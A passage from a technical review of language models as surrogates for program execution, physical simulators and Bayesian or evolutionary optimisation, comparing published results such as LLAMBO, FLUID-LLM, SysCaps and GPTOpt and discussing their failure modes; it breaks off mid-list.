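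A language model that traces a program step by step is slower than running the program, because it writes perhaps a hundred tokens per second while a computer executes millions of simple operations. To be faster than the program, the model needs a shortcut, such as a formula for the result. Conventional surrogates use a different shortcut, interpolating between past runs. The models tested in SURGE without worked examples had the program's code but no past results, so the benchmark doesn't show what a model could do with both.

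The one-second limit can't apply to every slow program, though, because some of them estimate π from random points. With a million points, such a program typically has an error of about 0.0016, so a model that answered 3.1416 would typically differ from its output by about 0.05%, however long the program took. The published curve combines all types of algorithm, so it doesn't show how the models did on these programs.

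Lyu and colleagues mention reasons other than speed to avoid running a program. The code may be untrusted and dangerous to run, or it may need an environment the user doesn't have. A model that predicts the output accurately could be useful in these cases even if it is slow.

### Newer models

Models have improved a lot at this task since 2024. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested four model families on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, without tools or code execution. Each case has a short run and a longer run of the same program. For the longer run, the model also had to give the values of several variables midway through a loop and just after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with missing answers counted as wrong.

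| Model | Short run | Longer run | Variables midway | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
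| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Reasoning made a much bigger difference than in SURGE. The results for variables matter for physical simulations, where an analyst often wants the system's intermediate states as well as the final number.

A model can predict the output of a long run without tracing every step if it notices a pattern in the intermediate results. For example, one program reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. When the input is "01" repeated 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times. The total is 2 after one repetition, 6 after two and 12 after three, and in general $k(k+1)$ after $k$ repetitions. The final answer is therefore 501 × 502 = 251,502.

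Shortcuts like this may be why the length of a run predicted errors so poorly. After adjustment for the model and the type of question, the estimated odds of an error rose by about 5% with each doubling of the number of executed steps, an increase that could not be distinguished from no effect. The longer inputs also produced different values and paths through the code, so the drop from 93% to 77% may not come from length alone.

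Accuracy on real library code was close to zero. The test ran one routine from NetworkX, a Python graph library, on 30 inputs. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and every other setting answered none correctly. One routine can't represent all library code, but many engineering programs are probably more like it than like a competition problem.

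These results don't show whether the one-second limit still holds, because the benchmark counts executed steps, not seconds. The models handle longer runs than the 2024 models did. But a computer finishes the 1,002 passes through that loop in less than a millisecond, while the researchers allowed each high-reasoning answer up to an hour, so even perfect predictions would save no time on programs this fast.

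A model that scores highly on a benchmark of short programs can do much worse when the inputs change. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) made ten new inputs for each of 684 functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark of short Python programs. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.1% on the original inputs to 79.6% on the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at about 99%. The original questions may have been in GPT-5.2's training data, or the model may have reasoned too little at the default settings the team used.

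Training on program runs can also help. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites a Meta experiment in which adding records of Python program runs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its CRUXEval accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9%.

### Models trained on fluid, building and wind-farm simulations

Fluid simulators divide space into small cells and compute the velocity and pressure in each one at every short time step. *FLUID-LLM* (Zhu, Bazaga and Liò, 2024) fine-tunes a language model to predict the fluid's next state from earlier ones, then feeds each prediction back in to get the following state. *LLM4Fluid* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop but keeps the language model's weights fixed in its main version. *SysCaps* (Emami, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model that reads a text description of a building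 or wind farm.

All three systems are trained on simulator runs rather than prompted. In the two fluid systems, added layers convert the flow data directly into the language model's internal representation, so the model never reads or writes the data as digits. The table gives one or two results for each system. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| System and task | Training data | Error of the baseline | Error of the system |
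|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, air over a wing, first 150 steps | Public set of simulated flows | 0.958 (MeshGraphNets) | 0.457 |
| Xiao and colleagues, collapsing column of water | 1,350 snapshots | 0.0157 (convolutional network) | 0.0150 |
| Emami and colleagues, hourly energy use of buildings | 330,000 simulated buildings | 0.679 (gradient boosting) | 0.450 |
| Emami and colleagues, power of wind farms | 300 layouts, each in 500 weather conditions | 0.196 (gradient boosting) | 0.035 |

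Zhu and colleagues reported the clearest gain over a specialised fluid model. With a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, their FLUID-LLM had half the error of MeshGraphNets, a neural network that passes information between neighbouring points of the simulation's mesh. A version with 125 million parameters had a much higher error of 0.716.

To find out whether training on text had helped, Zhu and colleagues replaced the small language model's weights with random ones. On the flow around a cylinder, the pretrained version was far better after one step (0.002 against 0.029) but hardly better over 150 steps (0.102 against 0.105). Over the wing, it stayed about 13% better. Fine-tuning changed only about 0.4% of the model's weights. If the random version had the same restriction, most of its weights stayed random, which would make it a weak control. Zhu and colleagues also don't compare their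 system's running time with the solver's.

LLM4Fluid compresses each snapshot of a fluid flow from about 49,000 numbers to 32, and a language model with 6.7 billion parameters predicts how those 32 numbers change. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that its error on a collapsing water column was 33% lower than that of Time-LLM, another system built on a language model. Compared with the best model without a language model, its error was only 5% lower on that flow, and 1% and 0.1% lower on two versions of a flow driven by a wave-shaped force.

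When the team replaced the language model with a single small layer, the error rose by 27% on one flow and 11% on another. The language model therefore helped in this design, unlike in the forecasting systems that Tan and colleagues tested, but ordinary sequence models without a language model did almost as well.

Xiao and colleagues use "zero-shot" in a third sense, for a system trained on one kind of flow and tested on another, though it still receives the latest snapshots of the new flow. Moving from a smooth version of a flow to a more turbulent one raised the error by less than 2% compared with training on the turbulent version. Moving from flow in a channel to the collapsing water column raised the error by 71%.

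### SysCaps

Emami and colleagues used a large language model only to prepare training data. Llama 2 7B turned each building's list of attributes, such as its type, floor area and opening hours, into a short description. A much smaller language model, BERT, converts the description into a list of numbers. Another network combines these numbers with a year of hourly weather data to predict the building's energy use in each of the 8,760 hours. The training data came from EnergyPlus, a standard building simulator.

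Describing buildings in text did little to improve accuracy. The same network had an error (NRMSE) of 0.450 on hourly energy use whether it received the building's attributes as a plain text list or as ordinary coded columns. Full-sentence descriptions raised the error to 0.53–0.54, probably because Llama omitted or changed about a tenth of the attributes. For the total yearly use of all buildings, text lists halved the error from 0.041 to 0.020, but the results varied so much between training runs that the gain is uncertain. These scores evidently divide the error by average energy use, not by the range as in the usual definition of NRMSE.

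The wind-farm results favoured text much more. With only 300 layouts to learn from, the network with coded columns overfitted and scored 0.212, while the one with text descriptions scored 0.035. Emami and colleagues suggest that text regularises the network when there are few systems to learn from. The training data still required 150,000 simulator runs, because each of the 300 layouts was simulated in 500 conditions.

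People can describe a building in their own words. For 11 of 14 building types, replacing the type with a synonym, such as "high school" for "secondary school", raised the error by less than 13%. Removing the type raised it by 54% on average. The system simulated a year of energy use for 960,000 building configurations in an hour on one graphics card.

The model underestimated energy use for floor areas absent from its training data and failed on buildings over 100,000 square feet, which were rare in that data. Because Llama tended to write large numbers with commas, it also made large errors when a user left them out.

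### Prompted models and physical simulators

Few published tests seem to prompt a recent general-purpose model to predict the output of an engineering, chemistry or energy simulator. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews work on the equations behind most simulations of flow, heat and stress, and lists 25 systems for solving them. In most, a language model sets up existing software, writes the solver's code or designs a neural network. Four predict the solution directly, but all four are purpose-built models.

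The list is selective and omits other kinds of simulators, so such tests may exist outside it. Among the prompt experiments, the closest to such a test is Lei and Cooper's battery experiment, in which GPT-5.4 predicted the scores of simulated electrodes from a handful of past results. But they judged the model by the designs it found, not by the size of its errors.

Most researchers seem to prefer keeping a real solver. In Pandey, Xu and colleagues' *OpenFOAMGPT* (2025), for example, the language model sets up and runs a standard fluid simulator. Having a model write the solver is harder. *WorldSolver* (2026) gave AI agents 168 physical phenomena to simulate, and many struggled to submit a program that ran within the time limit.

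Simulators can also supply training data for language models. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes a method that turns simulator runs into questions with checkable answers. Models trained on these questions improved on real olympiad problems in mechanics. This is evidence of better physical reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models can accurately predict a particular simulator's output.

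### How the predictions fail

The most dangerous failure is a plausible wrong number. A simulator that can't handle an input usually warns the user by crashing or printing an error, but a language model tends to return an ordinary-looking result. Spiess and colleagues tested this with inputs that made the short functions crash. GPT-5.2 predicted the correct error in 15% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. The prompt asked for an output value, which probably made the models more likely to make one up.

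How much an arithmetic slip matters depends on the system being simulated. In the gradient-descent example, an early slip hardly matters, because the search ends at 3 from any starting point. In the program with the running total, a slip stays in the total until the end, and in a turbulent flow, a small error grows.

Errors also accumulate over many steps, as they do when a model predicts a long list of values in sequence. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) had 15 models carry out written procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% for procedures with 5 steps to 20% for those with 95. If every model had the same constant risk of error at each step, accuracy at 95 steps would be close to zero, so some models must be far more reliable than others.

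*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's accuracy per step drops as it works through a long chain of steps, and that models make more mistakes once their own errors are in the context. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) reports that most models fail entirely when they have to track a program's state and apply its rules over a long run.

Trained models' errors also grow over many steps. FLUID-LLM's error over the wing was 0.007 after one step and 0.457 over 150 steps, about 65 times as large. Two of the baselines diverged.

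Finally, the predictions have no error bound. An engineer can rerun a solver with a finer grid or shorter time steps, and if the result hardly changes, the error is probably small. A language model has no equivalent setting. Asking it several times shows only how consistent it is, and a model that misreads the travelling-salesman program could give 21.51 every time. The three trained systems return a single prediction with no error bar, and Emami and colleagues left uncertainty for later work.

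The best remaining check is to compare the model's answers with a few real runs. Results from Spiess and colleagues suggest that this works fairly well for short programs. GPT-5.2 was right on about 80% of the altered inputs. It got every input right for 56% of the programs, compared with the 10% or so expected if its mistakes had fallen at random. Because the mistakes were concentrated in certain programs, a few known runs are good evidence of whether the model's other answers for the same program are right. The check covers only inputs similar to the ones tried. A user who tested SysCaps on buildings of ordinary size would not have discovered that it fails on the largest ones.

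## Optimisation with the language model as the surrogate

A search that uses a language model to predict scores may succeed because the model also suggests starting points and proposes new candidates. To judge the model as a surrogate, we have to measure the gain from each of these uses separately.

Liu and colleagues built LLAMBO on GPT-3.5 to tune hyperparameters. It uses the language model for all three jobs, which the team tested separately before combining them.

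### First guesses from a task description

Before any runs, LLAMBO prompts the language model for several "diverse yet effective" hyperparameter settings. The prompt names the machine-learning model to be tuned and lists its hyperparameters and their ranges. A longer version adds the dataset's size, column types and class balance. The longest also includes statistics, such as the number of columns that correlate strongly with the quantity to be predicted.

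To test the guesses, the team gave five of them as starting points to two conventional optimisers, a GP-based one and TPE, and ran each search for 25 trials. The language model was not used after that, so any gain had to come from the starting points. Even the shortest prompt led to lower regret than random, Sobol and Latin hypercube sampling, three standard ways of spreading points over the search space. Adding more information about the dataset to the prompt reduced regret further. The advantage was largest in the first five trials and lasted to the end.

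*Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) repeated the work with an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B. It followed the original protocol of five starting points, 25 trials and five runs, with 30 tasks. The model's guesses again lowered regret early in the search, and the results varied less from run to run. Llama's guesses were about as spread out as a Latin hypercube design, whereas GPT-3.5's had been less spread out than random points.

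The gain from dataset details is harder to interpret than the gain from the shortest prompt. These tests used five public datasets that come with a popular software library, and a few numbers can identify them. For example, a table with 150 rows, four numerical columns and three classes of equal size is almost certainly Iris, which appears in many tutorials. GPT-3.5 may therefore have recalled settings that worked on that dataset instead of reasoning from its size. The shortest prompt doesn't identify the dataset, so its gain must come from general knowledge of good settings.

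### Candidates for a target score

Once a few results exist, LLAMBO proposes new candidates by turning the prediction problem round. The prompt lists each past score followed by the settings that produced it, and ends with a target score and a blank. For an error that the search should minimise, the target is

$$s' = s_{\text{best}} - \alpha\,(s_{\text{worst}} - s_{\text{best}}).$$

Suppose the best error so far is 0.10 and the worst is 0.30. With $\alpha = -0.1$ the target is 0.12, slightly worse than the best result, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it is 0.098, slightly better. Liu and colleagues found that the candidates improved as they raised $\alpha$ from −0.5 to 0. Above 0 the average quality fell because the model had to extrapolate, although the best single candidate came at $\alpha = 0.01$. They chose $\alpha = -0.1$ for full searches.

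Given 5 to 30 past results, LLAMBO proposed candidates with lower average regret than TPE or random sampling did, and the gap was especially clear with five. Replacing the hyperparameter names with symbols and removing the problem description made the candidates worse. Rychert and colleagues also found that LLAMBO's candidates were better on average. The best candidate in each batch differed less between methods, since every method eventually found strong candidates.

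The prompt forbids rounded values and values at the edges of the allowed range. In an ablation on random-forest tasks, removing these instructions reduced the share of proposals that were legal and new from about 92% to 69%, leaving the surrogate fewer candidates to choose from.

### Two ways to score a candidate

LLAMBO's main surrogate predicts a value with an error bar. The prompt lists past settings and their scores as text, followed by the new settings, and the language model predicts the score. LLAMBO queries the model ten times and uses the mean of the answers as the value and their standard deviation as the error bar.

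At first the model's answers agreed too closely, so the error bars were too narrow. Liu and colleagues blamed the model's sensitivity to the order of the examples and shuffled them before each query, which improved both the predictions and the calibration. They acknowledge that shuffling has no firm basis in probability theory. The spread of answers now partly reflects sensitivity to order, which is different from uncertainty due to limited data.

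Ten samples also give a coarse error bar. If all ten answers are 0.91 and the best accuracy so far is 0.92, the standard deviation is zero and so is the expected improvement. The search will then prefer any other candidate with a small chance of exceeding 0.92, even if there is little evidence about either.

The alternative surrogate estimates the chance that a candidate is good. The prompt labels the best 25% of past results 1 and the rest 0, and asks for the new label. The justification comes from TPE. Let $\gamma$ be the share of results labelled good, $l(h)$ the density of settings $h$ among the good results, and $g(h)$ their density among the others. For TPE, expected improvement is proportional to the left-hand side below, and Bayes' rule gives the right-hand side:

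$$\left(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{g(h)}{l(h)}\right)^{-1} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid h)}{\gamma}.$$

Ranking candidates by their chance of being good is therefore the same as ranking them by TPE's expected improvement. With $\gamma = 0.25$, settings that are three times as common among good results as among the others have a 50% chance of being good, twice the base rate. This ranking doesn't account for how good a result might be, so a candidate with a 50% chance of barely reaching the top quarter scores the same as one with a 50% chance of setting a record.

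Liu and colleagues compared the two surrogates in a single run over 25 tasks. The surrogate that predicts a value finished ahead of the classifier, which was close behind until the last few trials. They suspect that the classifier leans towards the more common label in the prompt, here "not good".

### Where the original and the reproduction disagree

Both studies tested the value-predicting surrogate on unseen settings, with a growing number of results in the prompt, and compared it with a GP and SMAC's random forest.

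| | Original, GPT-3.5 | Reproduction, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest prediction error | LLAMBO, at every data size | SMAC |
| Best calibration | GP | GP |
| LLAMBO's error bars | Too narrow with few results, better with more | Too narrow, better with more |
| Without names and description | Larger errors | Larger errors |

Rychert and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the original claims, but their results on prediction, a surrogate's main purpose, contradict them. The language model was the most accurate of the three in the original study but less accurate than a random forest in theirs, and it was still overconfident.

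Several differences could explain this. The language model changed, and Rychert and colleagues rewrote the baselines using standard libraries, which may have made them stronger. Liu and colleagues also evaluated each component on only five tasks, all of which involved tuning a random forest, one of the cases where LLAMBO turned out to do best. Both studies did find that names and descriptions improve the predictions, most of all when there are few results.

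The language model also has to be large enough. With Gemma 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, Rychert and colleagues often got malformed answers with missing hyperparameters. The predicted scores bore no relation to the observed ones, and nearly identical candidates received very different rankings. They used the same prompts and answer parser as for the 70B model, so a different format might have made the smaller models work.

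### Whole searches

In the full test, Liu and colleagues gave every method the same five random starting points, so LLAMBO did not use its own first guesses. They ran each method five times per task, with 25 trials per run, on 25 tasks with public data and 25 with private or synthetic data. At every step LLAMBO proposed 20 candidates, predicted each one ten times and ran the one with the highest expected improvement. It had the lowest average regret on both groups of tasks and on 24 tasks from a second benchmark, and its lead was largest early in the search.

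The average final ranks on the public tasks, among ten methods, show where the lead came from:

| Model being tuned | LLAMBO | Best conventional optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2.02 | 3.66 |
| AdaBoost | 3.62 | 4.74 |
| Random forest | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| Support vector machine | 4.82 | 4.64 |
| Neural network | 5.06 | 4.40 |

On private and synthetic data, LLAMBO was again first for decision trees and random forests. For support vector machines, a standard GP optimiser had an average rank of 2.32 against LLAMBO's 4.88.

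Liu and colleagues leave the reason open, but the search space may explain it. For trees and forests, one hyperparameter sets how much a split must reduce the mixture of classes for the tree to use it, and its allowed range is 0 to 0.5. On a classification task, a value near the top of that range often stops the tree from splitting at all. A conventional optimiser has to run poor trials to discover this, whereas a language model trained on the software's documentation can keep the value near zero from its first proposal. The support vector machine has only three hyperparameters, and a GP can learn their effect quickly.

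If this is right, much of LLAMBO's advantage comes from good guesses, even in a test designed to exclude them. The methods start from the same five random points, but the language model makes its own proposals from the sixth trial onwards. We would expect good guesses to produce an early lead, so the lead doesn't show that the predicted scores were any good. The cleanest test would keep LLAMBO's candidates and have a GP choose among them. Lei and Cooper's searches came closer to isolating prediction, because the language model only scored candidates from a random or fixed list.

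In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the description of the dataset but kept the hyperparameter names. LLAMBO did slightly worse but still competed well with the conventional methods. They take this as evidence that LLAMBO doesn't depend on remembering particular datasets, which is fair, but the result is equally consistent with the model knowing which settings usually work for a random forest on any dataset.

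Rychert and colleagues' study can't confirm the full result because its plots of whole searches show only the conventional optimisers. LLAMBO also needs 200 predictions per trial. Liu and colleagues suggest using it early in a search and then switching to a method that needs less compute, which fits the evidence that it helps most at the start.

### Choosing offspring in evolutionary search

Hao and colleagues avoided most of the influence of background knowledge by calling the function a black box in their prompts and listing its inputs as unlabelled numbers between 0 and 1, so the language model has to work from past results. They used four standard test functions: the bowl-shaped Ellipsoid, the curved Rosenbrock valley, and Ackley and Griewank, which both have many local minima. Three of the four have their minimum at the exact centre of the range, which could make a model that tends to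 favour middle values look better than it is.

The team framed the selection of offspring either as regression, keeping those with the lowest predicted values, or as classification, labelling each one "better" or "worse". They tested accuracy on populations from the early, middle and late stages of an evolutionary run by having two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, pick the better half of the offspring. They scored the choices with F1, which combines the share of chosen offspring that were good with the share of good offspring that the model chose. Picking half at random scores about 0.5.

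| Model and method | F1, 5 inputs | F1, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, regression | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, classification | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, regression | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, classification | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Llama's classifications were no better than chance, and Mixtral rarely classified an offspring as good. Regression had modest success. Hanawa and colleagues' artificial surrogates were already useful at about 57% accuracy, although these compared an offspring with its parent. Accuracy tended to fall during the evolutionary run. Hao and colleagues suggest this happens because the data become unevenly spread as the population converges.

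Their most informative experiment changed only the selection step. Each parent produced three offspring, and the one to evaluate was chosen either by the language model or at random. The table gives the average best value found on the ten-input problems, where lower is better and zero is perfect.

| Function | Random choice | Llama 3 8B, regression | Llama 3 8B, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
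| Ellipsoid | 18.0 | 6.4 | 15.7 |
| Rosenbrock | 95.6 | 42.7 | 72.6 |
| Ackley | 12.9 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Griewank | 14.6 | 5.9 | 11.0 |

For both models, regression significantly outperformed random choice on all eight problems (four functions, each with five and ten inputs). Regression and random choice used the same starting points and the same way of producing offspring, so the gain must come from prediction. This is the clearest evidence in this line of work that a prompted model can be a useful surrogate without relying on background knowledge, though it does not show that the model beats a conventional surrogate.

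The comparison with conventional optimisers used a different algorithm, in which the language model ranked all the offspring and the simulator evaluated only the most promising. Each method had 300 evaluations. Over the eight problems, Llama with regression had an average rank of 3.4 among nine methods, against 3.9 for Bayesian optimisation with a GP and 2.9 for the best surrogate-assisted evolutionary algorithm.

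Some of the differences behind these ranks are large. On the Ellipsoid with ten inputs, the GP search reached 0.93 and the language model 24.4, where lower is better. On Griewank the values were 1.4 and 14.4. The language model did better on Ackley, at 11.8 against 17.3. The GP was significantly better on three problems and worse on two. The choice of evolutionary algorithm may have mattered more than the surrogate. The random-choice version in the selection experiment beat the language model's full search on all four problems with five inputs, assuming it also used 300 evaluations.

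Hao and colleagues concede that a language model can't match the speed of nearest-neighbour regression or a random forest, though they didn't time either. On two graphics cards, Llama 3 8B took about 20 to 30 seconds to make 50 predictions with five inputs, and 30 to 40 seconds with ten. At one batch of 50 for each real evaluation, a search of 300 evaluations would need between two and three hours for predictions. That is acceptable if each simulation takes an hour, but not if it takes a second. They also didn't test nearest neighbours or a random forest in the selection step, so we don't know whether the extra compute improves accuracy.

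### Learning from many functions in advance

Some researchers fine-tune the language model on past results instead of including them in the prompt. Zhang, Gong and Zhang (2025), in *Large Language Model as Meta-Surrogate for Data-Driven Many-Task Optimization*, fine-tuned T5, an older language model from Google, on evaluated points from 24 benchmark functions with 5, 10, 15 and 20 inputs. The prompt gives only the function's name, the number of inputs and the input values, and the model writes the predicted output.

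The model's accuracy depended heavily on how it wrote numbers. Zhang and colleagues use scientific notation with a sign, a single token for the power of ten, and then the digits one by one. They also weight the training loss so that a mistake in the sign, the power of ten or the leading digit counts 20 times as much as one in the last digit. With two other ways of writing numbers, the root mean squared error on functions of ten inputs rose from about 1,500 to more than a billion, presumably because a few wrong powers of ten inflated the average.

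| Surrogate | Error, 2,000 evaluations | Error, 10,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned T5 | 4,315 | 1,504 |
| GP | 11,392 | 5,637 |
| Radial basis function network | 12,708 | 7,717 |
| Neural network | 17,030 | 12,754 |

The conventional surrogates each learned from one function at a time, while T5 pooled data from every function and dimension. The method is designed to pool data, but part of its gain therefore comes from the extra data. The functions' values also differ by factors of thousands or more, so a few functions with huge values probably dominate these averages.

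Zhang and colleagues tested T5 on functions in a dimension (number of inputs) missing from its training data. It was about as accurate as a radial basis function network trained on 30 points from that dimension. They call this zero-shot, although T5 had already trained on the same functions in other dimensions. Thirty points are also very few for a conventional surrogate when there are many inputs. T5's accuracy fell when the number of inputs went far beyond the training range.

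They then ran evolutionary searches on the surrogate alone and used a single real evaluation to check the final answer. On one group of 24 tasks, with an algorithm called MaTDE, the T5 version beat the radial basis version on 16 and lost on five. It lost badly on a stepped function with 20 inputs, where its final answer scored about 34,800 and the radial basis version's scored 908. With the same evaluation budget, the T5 version beat MaTDE without a surrogate on ten tasks and drew on 14.

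A user with a new simulator can't benefit from this directly, because the model identifies a function by its name and was tested on new dimensions but not on new functions. The model would need thousands of runs of the new simulator, or data from closely related ones.

*GPTOpt* avoids that problem by learning to optimise in general from artificial functions, which need no simulator. Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2026) drew about 200,000 functions with 2 to 10 inputs from GPs and distorted many of them with jumps, plateaus and warped axes. They ran Bayesian optimisation on each with ten variants of the acquisition function, kept the most successful searches, and expanded them to about two million examples by swapping axes and reordering points. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce these searches step by step. At each step the model writes the next input to try, along with the mean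 and standard deviation that the GP predicted there.

In use, the model makes four proposals per step, and a short program picks the one with the highest expected improvement, calculated from the model's own figures. Fine-tuning took about seven days on two high-end graphics cards, and generating the searches took about 50,000 processor hours. Users don't have to repeat either step.

The team tested GPTOpt on 520 standard benchmark functions without names or descriptions. It was competitive with the best Bayesian optimisers and clearly ahead of the other language-model methods. GPT-5 with the same prompt did poorly, as did LLAMBO running on GPT-4o mini. The prompted models had only the numbers to rely on, and their advantage over conventional optimisers disappeared. This suggests that LLAMBO's earlier success came partly from recognising the problem.

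Meindl and colleagues also tested prediction on its own, giving the original Llama, GPTOpt and a GP the same history and the same candidate on 100 functions with five inputs. The original Llama predicted the mean reasonably well, but its standard deviations were so poor that its likelihood score was far worse than the GP's. GPTOpt, the fine-tuned model, had errors and a likelihood score close to the GP's. LLAMBO's error bars were also weaker than its predictions, and the GPTOpt result shows that training can largely correct this weakness.

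Any advantage GPTOpt has over the GP it imitates would have to come from text, which a GP can't use. On 25 tasks of tuning machine-learning models, adding a text description improved both GPTOpt and the original Llama. The team argues that memorised settings can't explain the gain, because GPTOpt beat the original Llama when both had the description. That comparison shows that the training helped, but not why the description did, and the tasks again included Iris and other classic datasets.

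The method handles at most ten continuous inputs, and its lead shrank in searches of 50 evaluations. A GP has plenty of data by then and is easier to run.

### Laboratory campaigns

In a laboratory, each evaluation is an experiment, and the candidates are often recipes that are hard to express as numbers. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, BO-ICL, that describes each material by the written procedure for making and testing it. A language model with fixed weights, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, uses in-context learning (ICL) to predict the result of a new procedure, with an uncertainty, from past procedures and their measured results. A standard Bayesian optimisation loop then chooses the next experiment.

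BO-ICL matched or beat Gaussian processes in tests on existing data for two problems, how well compounds dissolve in water and how efficiently catalysts convert methane into larger molecules. It then guided live experiments on catalysts for a reaction that turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into carbon monoxide and water.

*Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding* (2026), a chemistry paper that reviews such work, describes two campaigns that found catalysts with close to the equilibrium yield, the most the reaction can give under those conditions. The search took six iterations with a pool of 3,700 candidates and ten with a pool of 360,000.

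A large pool can be easy to search if enough of its candidates are good. If 1% of the candidates come close to equilibrium and each iteration is one experiment, six random picks would include a good one about 6% of the time. If 20% do, the chance rises to about 74%. The equilibrium yield shows that the final catalysts were good, but only a comparison with random picks, or with a GP choosing from the same pool, would show how much the language model contributed.

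An early trial shows how the method can go wrong. The 2023 preprint of *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis With In-Context Learning* describes a trial that began with 37 measured results for tungsten carbide catalysts. The team either had the model choose from 2,158 artificial recipes or asked it directly for a recipe that would yield 20% carbon monoxide. One proposal added nickel, which at higher temperatures also drives a competing side reaction that makes methane. The team expected the model to avoid nickel at high temperatures once the prompt contained that result. However, nickel's tendency to produce methane is textbook chemistry, so the model also failed to use background knowledge that should have helped.

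Evidence from molecular design is less favourable to general-purpose models. *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding* cites a finding that language models help Bayesian optimisation of molecules only after training on data from the field. It also describes LICO, which adds layers to a language model and trains it to predict many molecular properties from examples in the prompt. LICO achieved the best results on a benchmark that allows few evaluations. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (Ranković, Griffiths and Schwaller, 2026) starts from the view that language models are knowledgeable but overconfident, and trains its language model through a Gaussian process.

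The language model may not learn from the experiments at all. *Reasoning-Driven Design of Single-Atom Catalysts via a Multiagent Large Language Model Framework* (2026) reports that a group of GPT-4.1 mini agents improved both the activity and the stability of their catalysts over repeated rounds, and attributes this to the growing record of past designs. Results would improve steadily if the agents learned from that record, but they might also do so if the agents worked through ideas they already had while the search kept the best result so far, since that result can never get worse.

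Shuffling the results would test whether the model is using them or relying on prior knowledge. In a simulated campaign, where every candidate's true score is already known, the researchers could attach each past score to the wrong design in the prompt and run the search again. If the model finds equally good designs, it is relying on prior knowledge. Using randomised prompts, Nafar and colleagues showed that language models do respond to the results they are given when predicting a number. Prior knowledge can play a much larger role in proposing the next experiment, and a campaign that reports only its best catalyst can't show whether the model used the results.

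## Optimisation with a language model around a conventional surrogate or simulator

In the searches described so far, language models were better at first guesses than at predictions, and worst at estimating uncertainty. Many systems therefore use the language model for knowledge, proposals or a search strategy, and get the values that the search relies on from a fitted statistical model or the simulator itself.

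### Letting a Gaussian process check the proposals

Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, start from the observation that a language model's advantage shrinks as data accumulate, while a Gaussian process (GP) keeps improving. Their method adds a check to any optimiser in which a language model proposes points:

1. Fit a GP to all the results so far.
2. Find the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu + \beta\sigma$, which is the counterpart of the lower confidence bound for problems where higher is better.
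3. Ask the language model for a candidate of its own, given the problem description and the results.
4. Use the GP to decide what to do with the language model's candidate.
5. Run the chosen candidate, add the result and return to step 1.

Chang and colleagues propose three rules for step 4. The Transient rule chooses randomly between the two candidates, and the probability of choosing the GP's candidate rises towards 1 over the search.

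The Justify rule accepts the language model's candidate if the candidate's upper confidence bound is within a tolerance of the best one available. A candidate with a low predicted mean can therefore be accepted if the GP's uncertainty about it is high enough. Suppose $\beta$ is 2, the best bound is 1.00 and the tolerance is 0.2. A candidate with a predicted mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a bound of 0.9, so the rule accepts it. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the bound would be 0.7 and the rule would reject it.

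The Constrained rule uses the GP to draw several possible values, say ten, for the language model's candidate, and keeps those above the GP's highest predicted mean anywhere. It then refits the GP once for each value it kept, as if that value were a real result, and averages the refitted versions. This raises the predictions around the candidate, so the search tends to move there. If the rule keeps none of the values, the search ignores the candidate.

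Chang and colleagues prove that cumulative regret under the Transient and Justify rules grows at the same rate as in the same GP search without a language model, however bad the language model's suggestions are. The guarantee for the Constrained rule is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the true function suits the chosen kernel and has a known limit on its complexity, and that extreme noise is rare. The chance of following the language model, or the tolerance, must shrink fast enough that its sum over $T$ runs grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

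A guarantee about growth rates does little to limit wasted runs in a short campaign. If the chance of following the language model on run $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, which meets the theorem's condition, the search follows it on about 9 of the first 25 runs and 19 of the first 100. A useless model could therefore waste about a third of a 25-run budget without contradicting the theorem. In simulations, Chang and colleagues found that their method made existing language-model optimisers more reliable and beat a conventional GP search. They also used it in a 3D-printing experiment.

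### Letting preferences shift the Gaussian process

*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) starts from the idea that language models are better at naming a promising region than an exact point. Its method works as follows:

1. The language model suggests two starting points, and the researchers run them.
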